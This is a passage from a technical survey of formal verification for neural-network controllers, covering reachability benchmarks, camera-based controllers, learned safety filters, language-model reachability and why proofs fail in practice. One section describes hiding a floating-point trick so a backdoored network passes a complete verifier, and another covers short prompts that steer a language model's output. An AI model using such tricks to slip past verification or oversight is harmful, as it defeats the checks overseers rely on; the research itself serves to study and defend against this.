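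The two proofs ignore "clear of conflict" advisories, as earlier work on the envelope did. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders found violations for these two networks too.

In another test, a controller that steered an airship through random wind performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space. The dangerous gusts were unlikely, and Teuber and colleagues report that they found the problem only through verification.

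### How much of the safe region each method recovers

Bacci and colleagues prove safety only for the chosen initial set and the states reachable from it. In their cruise-control test, the cars start 30 to 50 m apart with the following car at exactly 36 m/s, and the proof does not cover most other combinations of speed and distance.

The size of the region a Lyapunov function certifies depends on the function and on $\kappa$. In the running example, every trajectory that starts at or above $-1$ eventually settles at $-1$, but with $V(x) = x + 1$ the condition holds only up to $x = 0.5/\kappa - 1$. This limit is $1$ for $\kappa = 1/4$ and $49$ for $\kappa = 0.01$, so requiring faster convergence shrinks the certified region.

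VerSAILLE can cover the whole safe region if the envelope does. For the braking vehicle, the states with a positive margin are exactly those from which a crash is avoidable. Forward tools have trouble near the edge of such a region. Even the best action there, full braking, only keeps the margin constant, so any excess in the computed set can extend past the edge. Teuber and colleagues conclude that approximation errors prevent existing closed-loop tools from proving safety for the entire region.

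The networks in all this work are small. Teuber and colleagues verified networks of up to 270 neurons and write that related infinite-time methods had not handled more than 30 in similar settings. Bacci and colleagues had already handled 128, though in discrete time and from limited initial sets. Li and colleagues illustrate their continuous-time conditions on an oscillator with only two state variables. Teuber and colleagues also write that the main bottleneck for further case studies is the shortage of neural controllers that are actually safe for all future time.

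## Do the methods scale to large networks, camera images and systems without equations?

Proofs over a fixed horizon cover networks only somewhat larger than the 270 neurons that Teuber and colleagues reached for unlimited time. According to Sasaki and colleagues, no controller in the 2026 competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Only the aircraft-advisory networks have more than 6 outputs. They produce nine scores, one per advisory, which together determine a single input to the plant. Verifiers that examine a network on its own can handle much larger ones, and alpha-beta-CROWN has handled an image network with 138 million parameters.

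A problem can become too hard for the tools if the network is larger, the plant has more state variables, or the horizon includes more control steps. It can also be too hard if the controller reads camera images instead of a few numbers, or if nobody has equations for the plant.

### Why the loop sets the limit

Five of the competition's benchmarks show how poorly the size of the network predicts difficulty.

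| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden neurons | Control steps | Verified on the full initial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | three tools, 3 to 7 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | three tools, 7 to 11 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 128 | 30 | two tools, 135 and 412 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | two tools, 33 and 3,466 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | none |

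The navigation controller has about a quarter as many neurons as the unicycle controller but took far longer to analyze. The docking controller has the largest network in the table, but JuliaReach's developers verified the same network once they halved the range of starting speeds.

To verify a network on its own, the user supplies an input set and the verifier checks one property over it. In a closed loop, the input set at each reading is the set the analysis computed at the previous one. If that set is too wide, more neurons become undecided, which loosens the bounds on the action and widens the next set further. Analysing many steps jointly avoids some of this excess but makes the problem much bigger, because it requires a copy of the network for each step, with the plant's equations between copies. Fifty copies of the unicycle's network contain 25,000 neurons, and the cart-pole benchmark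 would need 500 copies of its network.

According to Akinwande and colleagues, network size limits the tools that use mixed-integer encodings, and lost precision limits those that use set propagation. They also suggest that CORA failed on attitude control and the airplane in their discrete-time tests because its sets require more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network grow. The competition results fit this explanation poorly, since CORA verified both attitude control and the 12-variable quadrotor in continuous time.

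The quadrotor has twelve state variables, the most of any system proved safe in the competition, but six of them start at exactly zero. Learned value functions have reached 80 variables, but without a proven error bound. Manganaris and colleagues point out that many verifiers also accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise-linear activations. They add that the best robot controllers increasingly use transformers, the architecture behind language models, or diffusion models, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. They expect verification to reach such controllers, but with weaker guarantees than today's.

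### Replacing the camera with a generator

To bound the response of a controller that reads camera images, the analyst needs the set of images it could receive. Nobody can write down the set of all pictures that look like a runway, so more computing power would not be enough. Image verifiers usually start from one picture and let every pixel change slightly. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, object that this leaves out realistic changes such as skid marks and different lighting.

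They replace the camera with a *generator*, a network that turns a state into a plausible image. They train it against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones, and the pair is called a generative adversarial network (GAN). Their example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway. RoVer-CoRe later analysed the same task and steering rule by bounding the perception error instead. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two *latent variables* between $-1$ and $1$, which represent whatever else affects the picture, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

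The controller's input is a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Feeding the generator's output into the controller makes a single network with four inputs, which ordinary tools can analyse:

1. Divide the range of positions and headings into cells.
2. For each cell, use a network verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every value of the latent variables.
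3. Use the plant's equations to list the cells that the aircraft could occupy next.
4. Follow these links from cell to cell to find out whether the aircraft can leave the runway.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and approaches the centre within a few seconds. The proof is sound for every image the generator can produce, and it covers no others. To estimate how much this leaves out, they took each training image $o_i$, with its state $s_i$, and found the distance to the closest image that the generator $G$ can produce for that state:

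$$d_i = \min_z \lVert G(z, s_i) - o_i \rVert,$$

where $z$ stands for the latent variables. Small distances mean that the generator comes close to the training images. But the controller may still respond differently to a real image than to its nearest generated neighbour, and the 10,000 training images all came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator.

A poor generator can make the proof easier, because a controller that faces fewer images is easier to verify, but the proof then covers less of what the camera might see. Most verifiers couldn't handle the original generator, so Katz and colleagues trained two simpler versions, one of which showed signs of *mode collapse*, meaning that it produced too little variety. The analysis is stricter than reality in another way, because it lets the latent variables change freely at every step, so the picture may change between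 frames in ways that no real view would.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found that the computed sets were much too large, for two reasons. Bounding the steering angle separately discards how the angle depends on the state, as happens in any loop where a tool passes on only the range of the action. Rounding each result outward to whole cells enlarges the sets further at every step.

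For example, suppose a state shrinks by 10 per cent per step, and the cells are $[0, 0.5]$ and $[0.5, 1]$. One step takes the upper cell to $[0.45, 0.9]$, which overlaps both cells, so the analysis marks both as reachable. This rounding repeats at every step, so the analysis cannot show that the state approaches zero. If it rounds only after seven steps, the upper cell maps to about $[0.24, 0.48]$, which lies entirely in the lower cell.

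Cai and colleagues address the lost link by *composition*, which joins the plant's equations to the generator and controller so that the tool bounds the next state directly. The equations can become an extra layer for alpha-beta-CROWN. This can fail for the taxiing aircraft because its equations contain the tangent of the steering angle. If the bound on the angle reaches 90 degrees, the bound on the tangent is infinite. The alternative, combining exact star sets with a linearised plant, works only for ReLU networks of moderate size.

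*Unrolling* reduces the rounding by chaining several steps into one large network and rounding only at the end. Each step needs its own copy of the generator and controller and its own latent variables. For the aircraft, $k$ steps give a network with $2 + 2k$ inputs, which limits how many steps can be unrolled.

On the taxiing task, the older method's final reachable set was 2.75 times the size of the one computed with composition and unrolling. Cai and colleagues also analysed an emergency braking system whose generator produces 3,072 image values, 24 times as many as in the taxiing task and enough for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The older method could not prove any starting state of this system safe, whereas the new one made set-based analysis possible. Cai and colleagues describe this as the first attempt at reachability analysis for a closed loop with convolutional and transformer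 layers.

*Composition and unrolling* did not solve the braking problem, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still describes it as open. The controller sets the braking force 20 times a second, so a five-second stop takes 100 passes through the image generator, the perception network and the controller. The paper also compares image sources by plotting the perception network's distance estimates from their images against the true distances. This is more relevant to control than a difference in pixels, because the visibility of a change doesn't reliably indicate whether it alters the estimate.

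### Reachability inside a learned model

A camera-based system may also lack equations for the plant, and any equations it has may not describe the failure. Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy (2025) give the example of a robot arm that must not spill the contents of a bag. A person can recognise a spill in an image, but a spill is very hard to define in terms of positions and speeds.

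One method learns everything the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation needs. An encoder compresses camera images into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and a *world model* predicts how an action changes that state. A classifier, trained on labelled examples, marks the latent states that count as failures. Reinforcement learning then computes a safety value from runs simulated in the world model, which serves as a safety filter. The researchers tested the filter in simulation and on a real robot arm.

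The Hamilton-Jacobi theorems still apply, but to a learned system in which the latent state replaces the physical state, the world model supplies the dynamics, and the classifier defines the failure set. An exact value function would prove safety in this learned system. However, the trained value function is only approximate, and no theorem bounds the difference between the learned system and the real robot, so the only evidence that the robot is safe comes from tests.

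Compressing the images can also discard information needed to tell whether the robot can avoid failure. Suppose two arrangements of objects produce the same latent state, but the robot can avoid failure from only one of them. No function of the latent state can classify both correctly, however well it is trained. Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) address a related weakness by also treating latent states where the world model is very uncertain as failures. They set the uncertainty threshold from data, so this protection is statistical.

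### Constraints given in words

Each of these filters handles only one definition of failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a filter whose constraint is a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, turns two camera views, the sentence and the robot's own measurements into 2,048 numbers. The filter uses these numbers and the proposed action to compute a learned value. If the value is too low, the filter samples other actions and chooses the one closest to the proposed action whose value is high enough. The training runs come from a robot simulator rather than a learned world model.

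The table compares the robot's results without the filter and with each of two versions of it, on 50 scenes per task. One version uses camera images and text, and the other gets the objects' exact positions from the simulator.

| Task and measure | No filter | Images and text | Exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: collisions | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: task completed | 100% | 40% | 60% |
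| Wiping a table: collisions | 84% | 72% | 48% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 9% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 80% | 82% |
| Stacking four blocks: correct order | 0% | 64% | 94% |

(The stacking scenes were set up so that the unfiltered robot always reached for the wrong block.)

In the block-moving task, exact positions did not reduce collisions, so poor vision can't be the main reason that nearly half the runs still ended in a collision. In the wiping task, the camera-based filter prevented six collisions in 50 scenes, which could be chance, and it almost stopped the robot from wiping. But the filter does respond to the sentence. In a separate block-moving test, the robot touched an object it had been told to avoid in 26 per cent of runs and an unmentioned object in 74 per cent. With objects the filter had never seen in training, collisions with the forbidden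 object rose to 52 per cent.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models could define the failure set. They showed eleven models 250 images in which the robot had disturbed a forbidden object and 250 in which it had not. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56 per cent of the failures, and two models recognised none. They therefore trained the filter on distances from the simulator. They state that the filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the constraint.

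### A humanoid's chance of falling

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded runs to learn a safety value for a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. The value predicts whether the robot, under a fixed controller, will fall or be hit by a ball. Its inputs are the robot's physical state, and the dynamics come from a simulator. Limits on the robot's height, tilt and contact with obstacles define failure.

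The usual discounted update computes each state's value using only the next state, so the effect of a fall spreads back through the learned values one step per update. λ-Reachability instead looks ahead a random number of steps and uses the worst safety signal over those steps. It includes the learned value of the last state only some of the time, which makes the update a contraction. In the main experiments, the look-ahead would average 100 steps if the recordings were unlimited in length.

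The most important error for a safety monitor is to label a state safe when it leads to failure. The table shows what share of the states that led to failure were labeled safe.

| Test | λ-Reachability | One-step update | Trained directly on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulation | 0.2% | 49% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulation | 6.5% | 60% | 2.7% |
| Moving obstacles, simulation | 6.1% | 60% | 2.1% |
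| Flat ground, real robot | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Moving obstacles, real robot | 31% | 72% | 23% |

Looking further ahead clearly helps, but all the networks learned in simulation. On the real robot, even the one trained directly on outcomes missed at least a fifth of the dangerous states. Most of λ-Reachability's errors on the robot probably come from differences between the robot and the simulator. On flat ground, a much shorter look-ahead did slightly better on the robot, missing 19 per cent of the dangerous states. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensor readings make distant events harder to predict.

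They prove that the update has a single solution, which approaches the true safety value as the look-ahead grows. They also prove that with a finite average look-ahead, the exact solution can only underestimate the danger, so it may classify an unsafe state as safe but never a safe state as unsafe. The theorem does not bound the error of a trained network. In principle, Lin and Bansal's sampling test could certify a violation rate for the simulated robot, but Chen and colleagues report only measured error rates.

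### Language models and software agents

A language model also generates text by repeating a simple step. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of one), and one token is added. Reachability analysis can treat the text as the state, the model as the dynamics and harmful texts as the failure set. But the usual formula never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If the software draws tokens at random without excluding unlikely ones, every text is reachable, so the reachable set is useless as a safety bound. Researchers therefore have to ask how likely a text is, or study a version that always picks the most likely token.

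In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Aman Bhargava and colleagues studied which next tokens a user can get from a language model by putting a short prompt before a fixed text. They took the model's most likely token as its output. For models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, prompts of at most ten tokens could produce the correct next token of a Wikipedia passage more than 97 per cent of the time. Some short prompts made the least likely token the most likely.

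Each successful prompt proves that its token is reachable, so the experiment gives an under-approximation of the reachable set. A failed search does not prove that a token is unreachable, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ prompts of length ten, too many to check. Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs are unreachable for a single self-attention head, one small component of a transformer. This bound is sound but does not extend to a whole language model.

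In *Taming AI Bots*, Stefano Soatto and colleagues (2023) define a language model's states as meanings rather than individual texts. They prove that suitable prompts can steer the model to any meaning, under assumptions about what a well-trained model has learned. The result applies to an idealised model, and it shows what an attacker could do without placing a limit on it.

Another approach changes the model's internal activations while it generates text. Emily Cheng, Marco Baroni and Carmen Amo Alonso (2024) compute the smallest correction that keeps an activation in a region that a trained classifier associates with acceptable text. In reachability terms, the activation is the state, the network's layers are the dynamics, and everything outside the region is the failure set. The method guarantees that the activation stays in the region, but whether the text is acceptable depends on the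 classifier and has to be tested.

Sathwik Karnik and Somil Bansal (2025) apply a learned safety value to the same kind of internal state. The value predicts several tokens in advance whether a text will become toxic, and a filter can then alter the activations. Ravi Pandya and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to agents that act through a language model in simulated driving and online commerce. The state is the agent's latent representation of its situation, the simulator determines what follows from each output, and the failures are collisions and bankruptcy. Both studies use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in training, but their evidence for safety is experimental, and neither gives a sound bound on what the model or agent can do.

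### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to AI systems in general, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The proof can also be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The closed-loop tools already have this structure, with the plant's equations as the world model and the failure set as the specification.

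One argument for the proposal is that testers can try only a small share of the situations a capable system may meet or bring about, whereas a proof covers every situation in the model and makes its assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. Nobody has to understand how the AI works, as VerSAILLE's control envelopes already show on a small scale. The world model can also be incomplete, like a plant model that allows for any wind up to a certain strength. People could even let an untrusted AI search for the proofs, because a simple program can check a proof that was very hard to find.

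The British research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme to develop this approach. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2024) addresses the objection that nobody knows the correct world model. It considers many possible models, weighted by how well each explains the data, and derives limits on the probability of harm under the true one. A system using these limits would reject an action if a sufficiently plausible model predicts too much harm. The limits hold only if the true model is among the candidates, and the paper leaves a practical version to future work.

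In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most involve systems too complex to model, such as human bodies and societies, and that even with the right equations, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He concludes that proofs will cover rough approximations of the physical world for short periods at best, and he doubts that AI will improve the models soon enough to help.

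Adding more uncertainty to the model does not fully answer him. A model that allows for everything a crowd of people might do will usually include some sequence of events that ends in disaster, so the verdict will be "unknown" for almost any AI worth using. Narrowing the model to get a proof risks excluding what actually happens. Closed-loop tools already face this trade-off with a dozen state variables and known equations. Specifying failure is just as difficult. Tabbara and colleagues had to define it by distances because vision-language models could not reliably recognise a disturbed object, and "harm to society" is far less precise.

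These objections are much weaker when a system can affect the world only through a narrow, well-understood channel. For example, engineers could plausibly prove that the software in a DNA synthesis machine rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But proving that every sequence it accepts is harmless would require a model of what those sequences do in a living body. The approach of Dalrymple and colleagues can work only if enough of the serious risks resemble the first problem, or if scientists become able to model the second. Dickson argues that the most serious risks resemble the second and that scientists will not develop adequate models in time.

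## What can make a proven bound false of the real system?

A proof about a plant is a theorem about a model of it, even if the plant is simple enough to model well. The proof can be correct and the real state can still leave the computed set if the deployed system differs from the model in a way the proof does not allow for.

### Rounding in the network and in the verifier

Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers. The deployed network runs in *floating point*, a format that keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. The 64-bit version keeps 53 binary digits. Near $\omega = 2^{54}$ the numbers it can store are 4 apart, so $\omega + 1$ rounds back to $\omega$, and the order of addition changes the result:

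$$(\omega + 1) - \omega = 0, \qquad (\omega - \omega) + 1 = 1.$$

Suppose someone adds the term $1 - ((\omega+1)-\omega)$ to the action in the running example, $x' = x - N(x)/2$. Over the real numbers this term is zero, so the proof that the state stays in $[-1, 1]$ still holds. But a computer that evaluates the term as written rounds $\omega+1$ to $\omega$ and gets 1. The state $-1$, which should stay fixed, then falls by $1/2$ at every step.

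In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) hid a similar cancellation in a network, but there the rounding error occurred inside the verifier. They targeted MIPVerify, which uses a mixed-integer encoding and can in theory settle every such question about a ReLU network. The deployed network added the numbers in a harmless order, but the solver behind MIPVerify did not. With each of three solvers and 8,500 settings of the network's parameters, MIPVerify reported that all inputs belonged to one class, although some belonged to the other.

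Zombori and colleagues then attached this network to a digit classifier as a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for behaviour the attacker chooses. A top-left pixel brighter than 0.05 activated the backdoor, yet the extended network passed verification exactly as the original did. Weights as large as $2^{54}$ are easy to spot, so they also showed how to spread them over 20 or 50 layers. Changing the weights very slightly defeats this attack, but the researchers expect that other attacks are possible.

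Rounding can also break proofs about networks that nobody has tampered with, as Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter its class. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering the class and added random changes of around $10^{-7}$ to try to make rounding error alter it. Across 64 images and five ways of computing the same network, they found counterexamples to the proved property in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

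The search deliberately starts at the edge of what MIPVerify can prove, so typical inputs would fail far less often. CROWN could not prove the property for any of the darkened digits, so its loose bounds prevented false proofs there. But when Jia and Rinard also chose the weights, they got a false proof from CROWN too.

In a control loop, a rounding error acts like a small disturbance to the action. If errors grow by 10 per cent per step, as in the earlier example, rounding errors of $10^{-6}$ at each step add up to about 0.0012 after 50 steps, which exceeds the cart-pole benchmark's unusually strict tolerance.

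The usual remedy is *outward rounding*, in which the tool rounds every lower bound down to the next number the computer can store, and every upper bound up. In the example, $\omega + 1$ then lies in $[\omega, \omega + 4]$, subtracting $\omega$ gives $[0, 4]$, and the added term lies in $[-3, 1]$. This last interval contains both the exact value, 0, and the computer's value, 1. It is so wide that the tool can no longer prove that the state stays in $[-1, 1]$, so the tool correctly returns "unknown".

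However, a tool that simplifies the expression first computes $\omega - \omega = 0$ exactly, so no rounding occurs. The resulting bound is correct for the real-number network but false for a computer that adds in the other order. Outward rounding therefore covers the deployed network only if the tool uses the same order and precision as the hardware, or encloses every order the hardware might use. Otherwise, an attacker could design a network that passes a verifier that is sound over the real numbers but behaves differently on the deployed hardware.

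Jia and Rinard recommend that developers state which implementations their results cover. They also suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough relative to the rounding error, rounding each output to the nearest permitted value eliminates the error.

### Errors in the code and in the specification

In VNN-COMP 2023, the tool Marabou returned "verified" for every property in a set of image networks, and no other participant could find a violation. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

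Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, give this example and describe a way to catch such errors. They choose a random point in the neighbourhood a verifier will check and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also train the network adversarially to be correct nearly everywhere else, so that the usual search for violations fails and the verifier has to attempt a proof. They discard any planted point that a stronger search can find. Any verifier that returns "verified" for one of the remaining cases must have a bug.

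The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 planted violations, and it exposed bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Passing it is weaker evidence than failing it, since a verifier that always returns "unknown" also passes, and the benchmark tests only classifiers, not networks controlling a plant. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead constructs networks whose properties are known to be true. It reports several problems with numerical tolerances and another bug in popular verifiers.

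A *proof-producing* verifier outputs a certificate that a much simpler program can check, so users don't have to trust the verifier's search. In the running example, the proof that $N(x) \le 1$ on $[-1, 1]$ has two cases. If the second neuron is off, then $x \le 0$ and the output is $x + 1$, so a violation would require $x + 1 > 1$. Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 0$, which is impossible. If the second neuron is on, the output is exactly 1, so there is no violation. The certificate lists the cases and how to combine the inequalities in each. The checker only has to confirm the sums, which it can do in exact fractions, and check that no case is missing. Isac and colleagues built a verifier of this kind in 2022. Zhou and colleagues point out that such proofs are specific to one verifier and cannot be used to test others.

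No checker can determine whether the property is the one the engineer intended. In the attitude-control benchmark, Sasaki and colleagues write that the system should not reach an unsafe set, but then give the aim as showing that this specification does not hold. Three tools verified that the system avoids the set. For immrax, the results table lists the property as falsified, but the text lists it as verified. The same report gives the aircraft advisories as climbs and descents of 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound, whereas Teuber and colleagues give similar advisories in feet per minute. These may be errors only in the text, but a similar mistake in the code would lead a tool to prove the wrong property.

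### Timing

In the single-pendulum benchmark, the same network passed with sample-and-hold control and failed with continuous control. The error can go either way, as in the simpler plant $dx/dt = u$ with the controller $u = -10x$. If the controller acts continuously, 37 per cent of the starting value remains after 0.1 seconds. If it reads the state every 0.1 seconds and holds its action between readings, the state is exactly zero at the next reading. The digital controller therefore meets a requirement to reduce the state by at least 90 per cent within 0.1 seconds, but the continuous one does not.

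With $u = -30x$, the continuous version settles even faster. But the digital version multiplies the state by $1 - 3 = -2$ at each reading, so the state grows without limit, and a bound proven for the continuous version would be false for the digital one.

Real controllers also need time to compute. If the action $-10x$ takes effect one reading late, a state that starts at 1 cycles through 1, 1, 0, $-1$, $-1$, 0 and never settles. The analyst can include this delay by adding the previous reading as a state variable.

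CLIPPER's proofs, which cover only Euler steps, have a similar gap. An analyst could extend them to continuous time by using the disturbance $\epsilon$ that Akinwande and colleagues include in the next state:

$$x + \bigl(f(x,u) + \epsilon\bigr)\,\delta.$$

If the rate of change itself changes no faster than $M$, an Euler step of length $\delta$ is wrong by at most $M\delta^2/2$, so including $M\delta/2$ in $\epsilon$ covers the error. For a car that accelerates at up to 5 m/s², with steps of 0.1 seconds, this adds 0.25 m/s of uncertainty to the speed at which its position changes. The proof must also cover the motion between steps. At 20 m/s, the car is always within 1 m of its position at the nearest step, so enlarging every obstacle by 1 m is enough. Both allowances make the proof more conservative.

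### Forces and people that the model leaves out

A plant model can be wrong about what disturbances do as well as how large they are. The unicycle benchmark includes a small disturbance to the car's acceleration, and JuliaReach's developers treated it as an unknown constant. It is so small that this probably didn't affect the verdict. But take a weight on a spring,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -x + d,$$

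which starts at rest at $x = 0$. A constant push of $d = 0.1$ never moves it further than 0.2. If the push reverses direction at the end of every swing, the weight reaches 0.2, then $-0.4$, then 0.6, and so on without limit. A proof for constant disturbances would miss this.

In the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may respond to an advisory with any of up to three accelerations. In one instance, the aircraft is descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another aircraft about 130 feet below. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified this instance for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, and falsified it for one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. The specification requires safety for every permitted choice, so this instance violates it. JuliaReach's developers tested only the middle acceleration but listed the instance as verified.

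Choosing the worst acceleration at each step isn't necessarily the worst strategy over all ten steps, because a different acceleration could lead to a different advisory. CORA and CROWN-Reach verified both fixed strategies for an aircraft descending at 19.5 feet per second, but these are only two of up to 59,049 possible acceleration sequences.

### Fitting the disturbance set to recordings

*Conformance testing* compares a model with recordings of the real system. The engineer computes the model's reachable set from each recorded start and checks that the recorded run stays inside it. If a run leaves the set, the engineer enlarges the disturbance set until the reachable set contains the run. Hendrik Roehm and colleagues (2016) call this containment *reachset conformance*. It is the right relation for safety because a proof that the model's reachable sets avoid the failure set also applies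 to the real system if those sets contain everything the system does.

In the braking example, full braking should slow the vehicle at 1 m/s². Suppose the recordings show decelerations between 0.85 and 1. The disturbance set then has to reach 0.15, and the stopping distance from 2 m/s,

$$\frac{v^2}{2(1-d)},$$

rises from 2 m to 2.35 m. The analyst can still prove that a vehicle 3 m from the wall stops in time. If a recording on a wet floor shows only 0.6, the set has to reach 0.4 and the stopping distance becomes 3.33 m, so the proof fails. This is correct for the wet floor but needlessly cautious for a dry one. Any allowance above $1/3$ has the same effect. A larger disturbance set is more likely to be true of the real vehicle, but fewer starting states are provably safe under it.

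An engineer cannot tell from recordings whether the set is large enough for unrecorded conditions. Testing the enlarged model on fresh recordings gives a statistical guarantee, like those for learned value functions, that holds only for conditions similar to the ones sampled. A camera adds another possible source of modeling error, because a proof that uses an image generator covers only the images the generator can produce.

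*Data-driven reachability* bounds the next states for every model that fits the data, rather than for a single model. Suppose the plant is $x' = ax + w$, where $a$ is unknown and the noise $w$ is between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. If the plant is recorded moving from 1 to 0.55, $a$ must be between 0.45 and 0.65. If it is also recorded moving from 2 to 0.96, $a$ must be between 0.43 and 0.53. Together, these steps limit $a$ to $[0.45, 0.53]$, so the next state from anywhere in $[-1, 1]$ lies in $[-0.63, 0.63]$. Amr Alanwar and colleagues (2021) extended this idea to many state variables with *matrix zonotopes*, which are zonotopes whose centre and generators are matrices.

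The result is sound only if the assumptions about the data are true. If the noise can reach 0.2, $a$ may be as high as 0.58 and the next state as high as 0.78, which is outside the computed set. For a nonlinear plant, the analyst also needs a limit on how much the plant's behaviour can change between recorded states, usually a Lipschitz constant. No finite set of recordings can prove such a limit, because the plant could behave differently between the recorded states.

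Some methods leave the error bound to the user. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) looks for faults in ordinary control software and uses a trained network to model the plant. It adds an error term for the difference between this network and the real plant, and the term's upper limit is "assumed to be given". The tool uses reachability analysis to rule out sequences of control decisions that cannot cause a violation, then searches the rest. If the limit is too small, the tool may rule out a dangerous sequence and never test it.

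### Changes after the proof

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights. If an engineer changes one constant in the running example, from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$ to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1.01)$, the action at $x = -1$ becomes 0.01 and the next state is $-1.005$, so the interval $[-1, 1]$ is no longer invariant. The larger interval $[-1.01, 1]$ is invariant, but it requires a new proof and may touch the failure set. Retraining and fine-tuning change thousands of weights at once, and rounding the weights to fit a cheaper chip also changes the network.

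The new proof can reuse parts of the old one. For a finite horizon, the engineer can keep the old sets $X_0, X_1, \dots$ and check that the new network takes every state in each $X_i$ into $X_{i+1}$, with the motion in between still clear of the failure set. These checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. If one fails, the tool recomputes the sets from that step on. An invariant set needs only one such check, and with VerSAILLE the engineer repeats only the test of the network against the control envelope. Shubham Ugare and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the splits from an earlier branch-and-bound run, because splits that helped with the old network usually help with a similar one.

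All of these methods save time only when the new network behaves much like the old one and the earlier proof left some slack. If the old sets were exact, even a tiny change could push a state outside them. A controller that keeps learning while in use needs a check before every update takes effect.

### Detecting a broken assumption

During operation, a *runtime monitor* can compare the measured state with the proven sets. If the sets are boxes, this takes two comparisons per state variable at each reading. If the measured state is outside its set, some assumption has failed, but the check doesn't identify which one. An assumption can also fail while the state stays inside its set.

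A stricter monitor also checks each step. It uses the last measured state and the action to compute which states the model allows at the next reading, and raises an alarm if the measured state is not one of them. Suppose the model of the braking vehicle allows a net deceleration between 0.8 and 1 m/s². Full braking for 0.1 seconds must then slow the vehicle from 2 m/s to between 1.90 and 1.92 m/s. A speed of 1.95 m/s would mean the vehicle is decelerating at only 0.5 m/s², even if its position still looks normal. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex derives monitors of this kind from a model that a theorem prover has verified, and proves that the monitor's conditions are sufficient.

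An alarm may still come too late. If the vehicle started 3 m from the wall, it is now 2.8 m away and needs 3.8 m to stop with the weakened brakes, so braking can no longer prevent a collision. Sensor noise delays the alarm further. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.03 m/s, the monitor has to accept anything from 1.84 to 1.98 m/s, so the reading of 1.95 m/s raises no alarm. A monitor therefore protects the system only if the proof leaves enough margin to detect the fault and a fallback still works under the conditions that caused the alarm.

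### What to ask of a claimed verification

- What exactly is the property, in which units, from which starting states and for how long?
- Is the verified network the one in use, with the same weights, precision and order of operations?
- Does the model include the control period and the computing delay, and does the proof cover the motion between steps?
- Which disturbances, parameter errors and human responses does the proof allow, and what measurements support those limits?
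- Has a second tool or a proof checker confirmed the verdict?
- What would reveal a broken assumption during operation, and could the system still reach safety from there?
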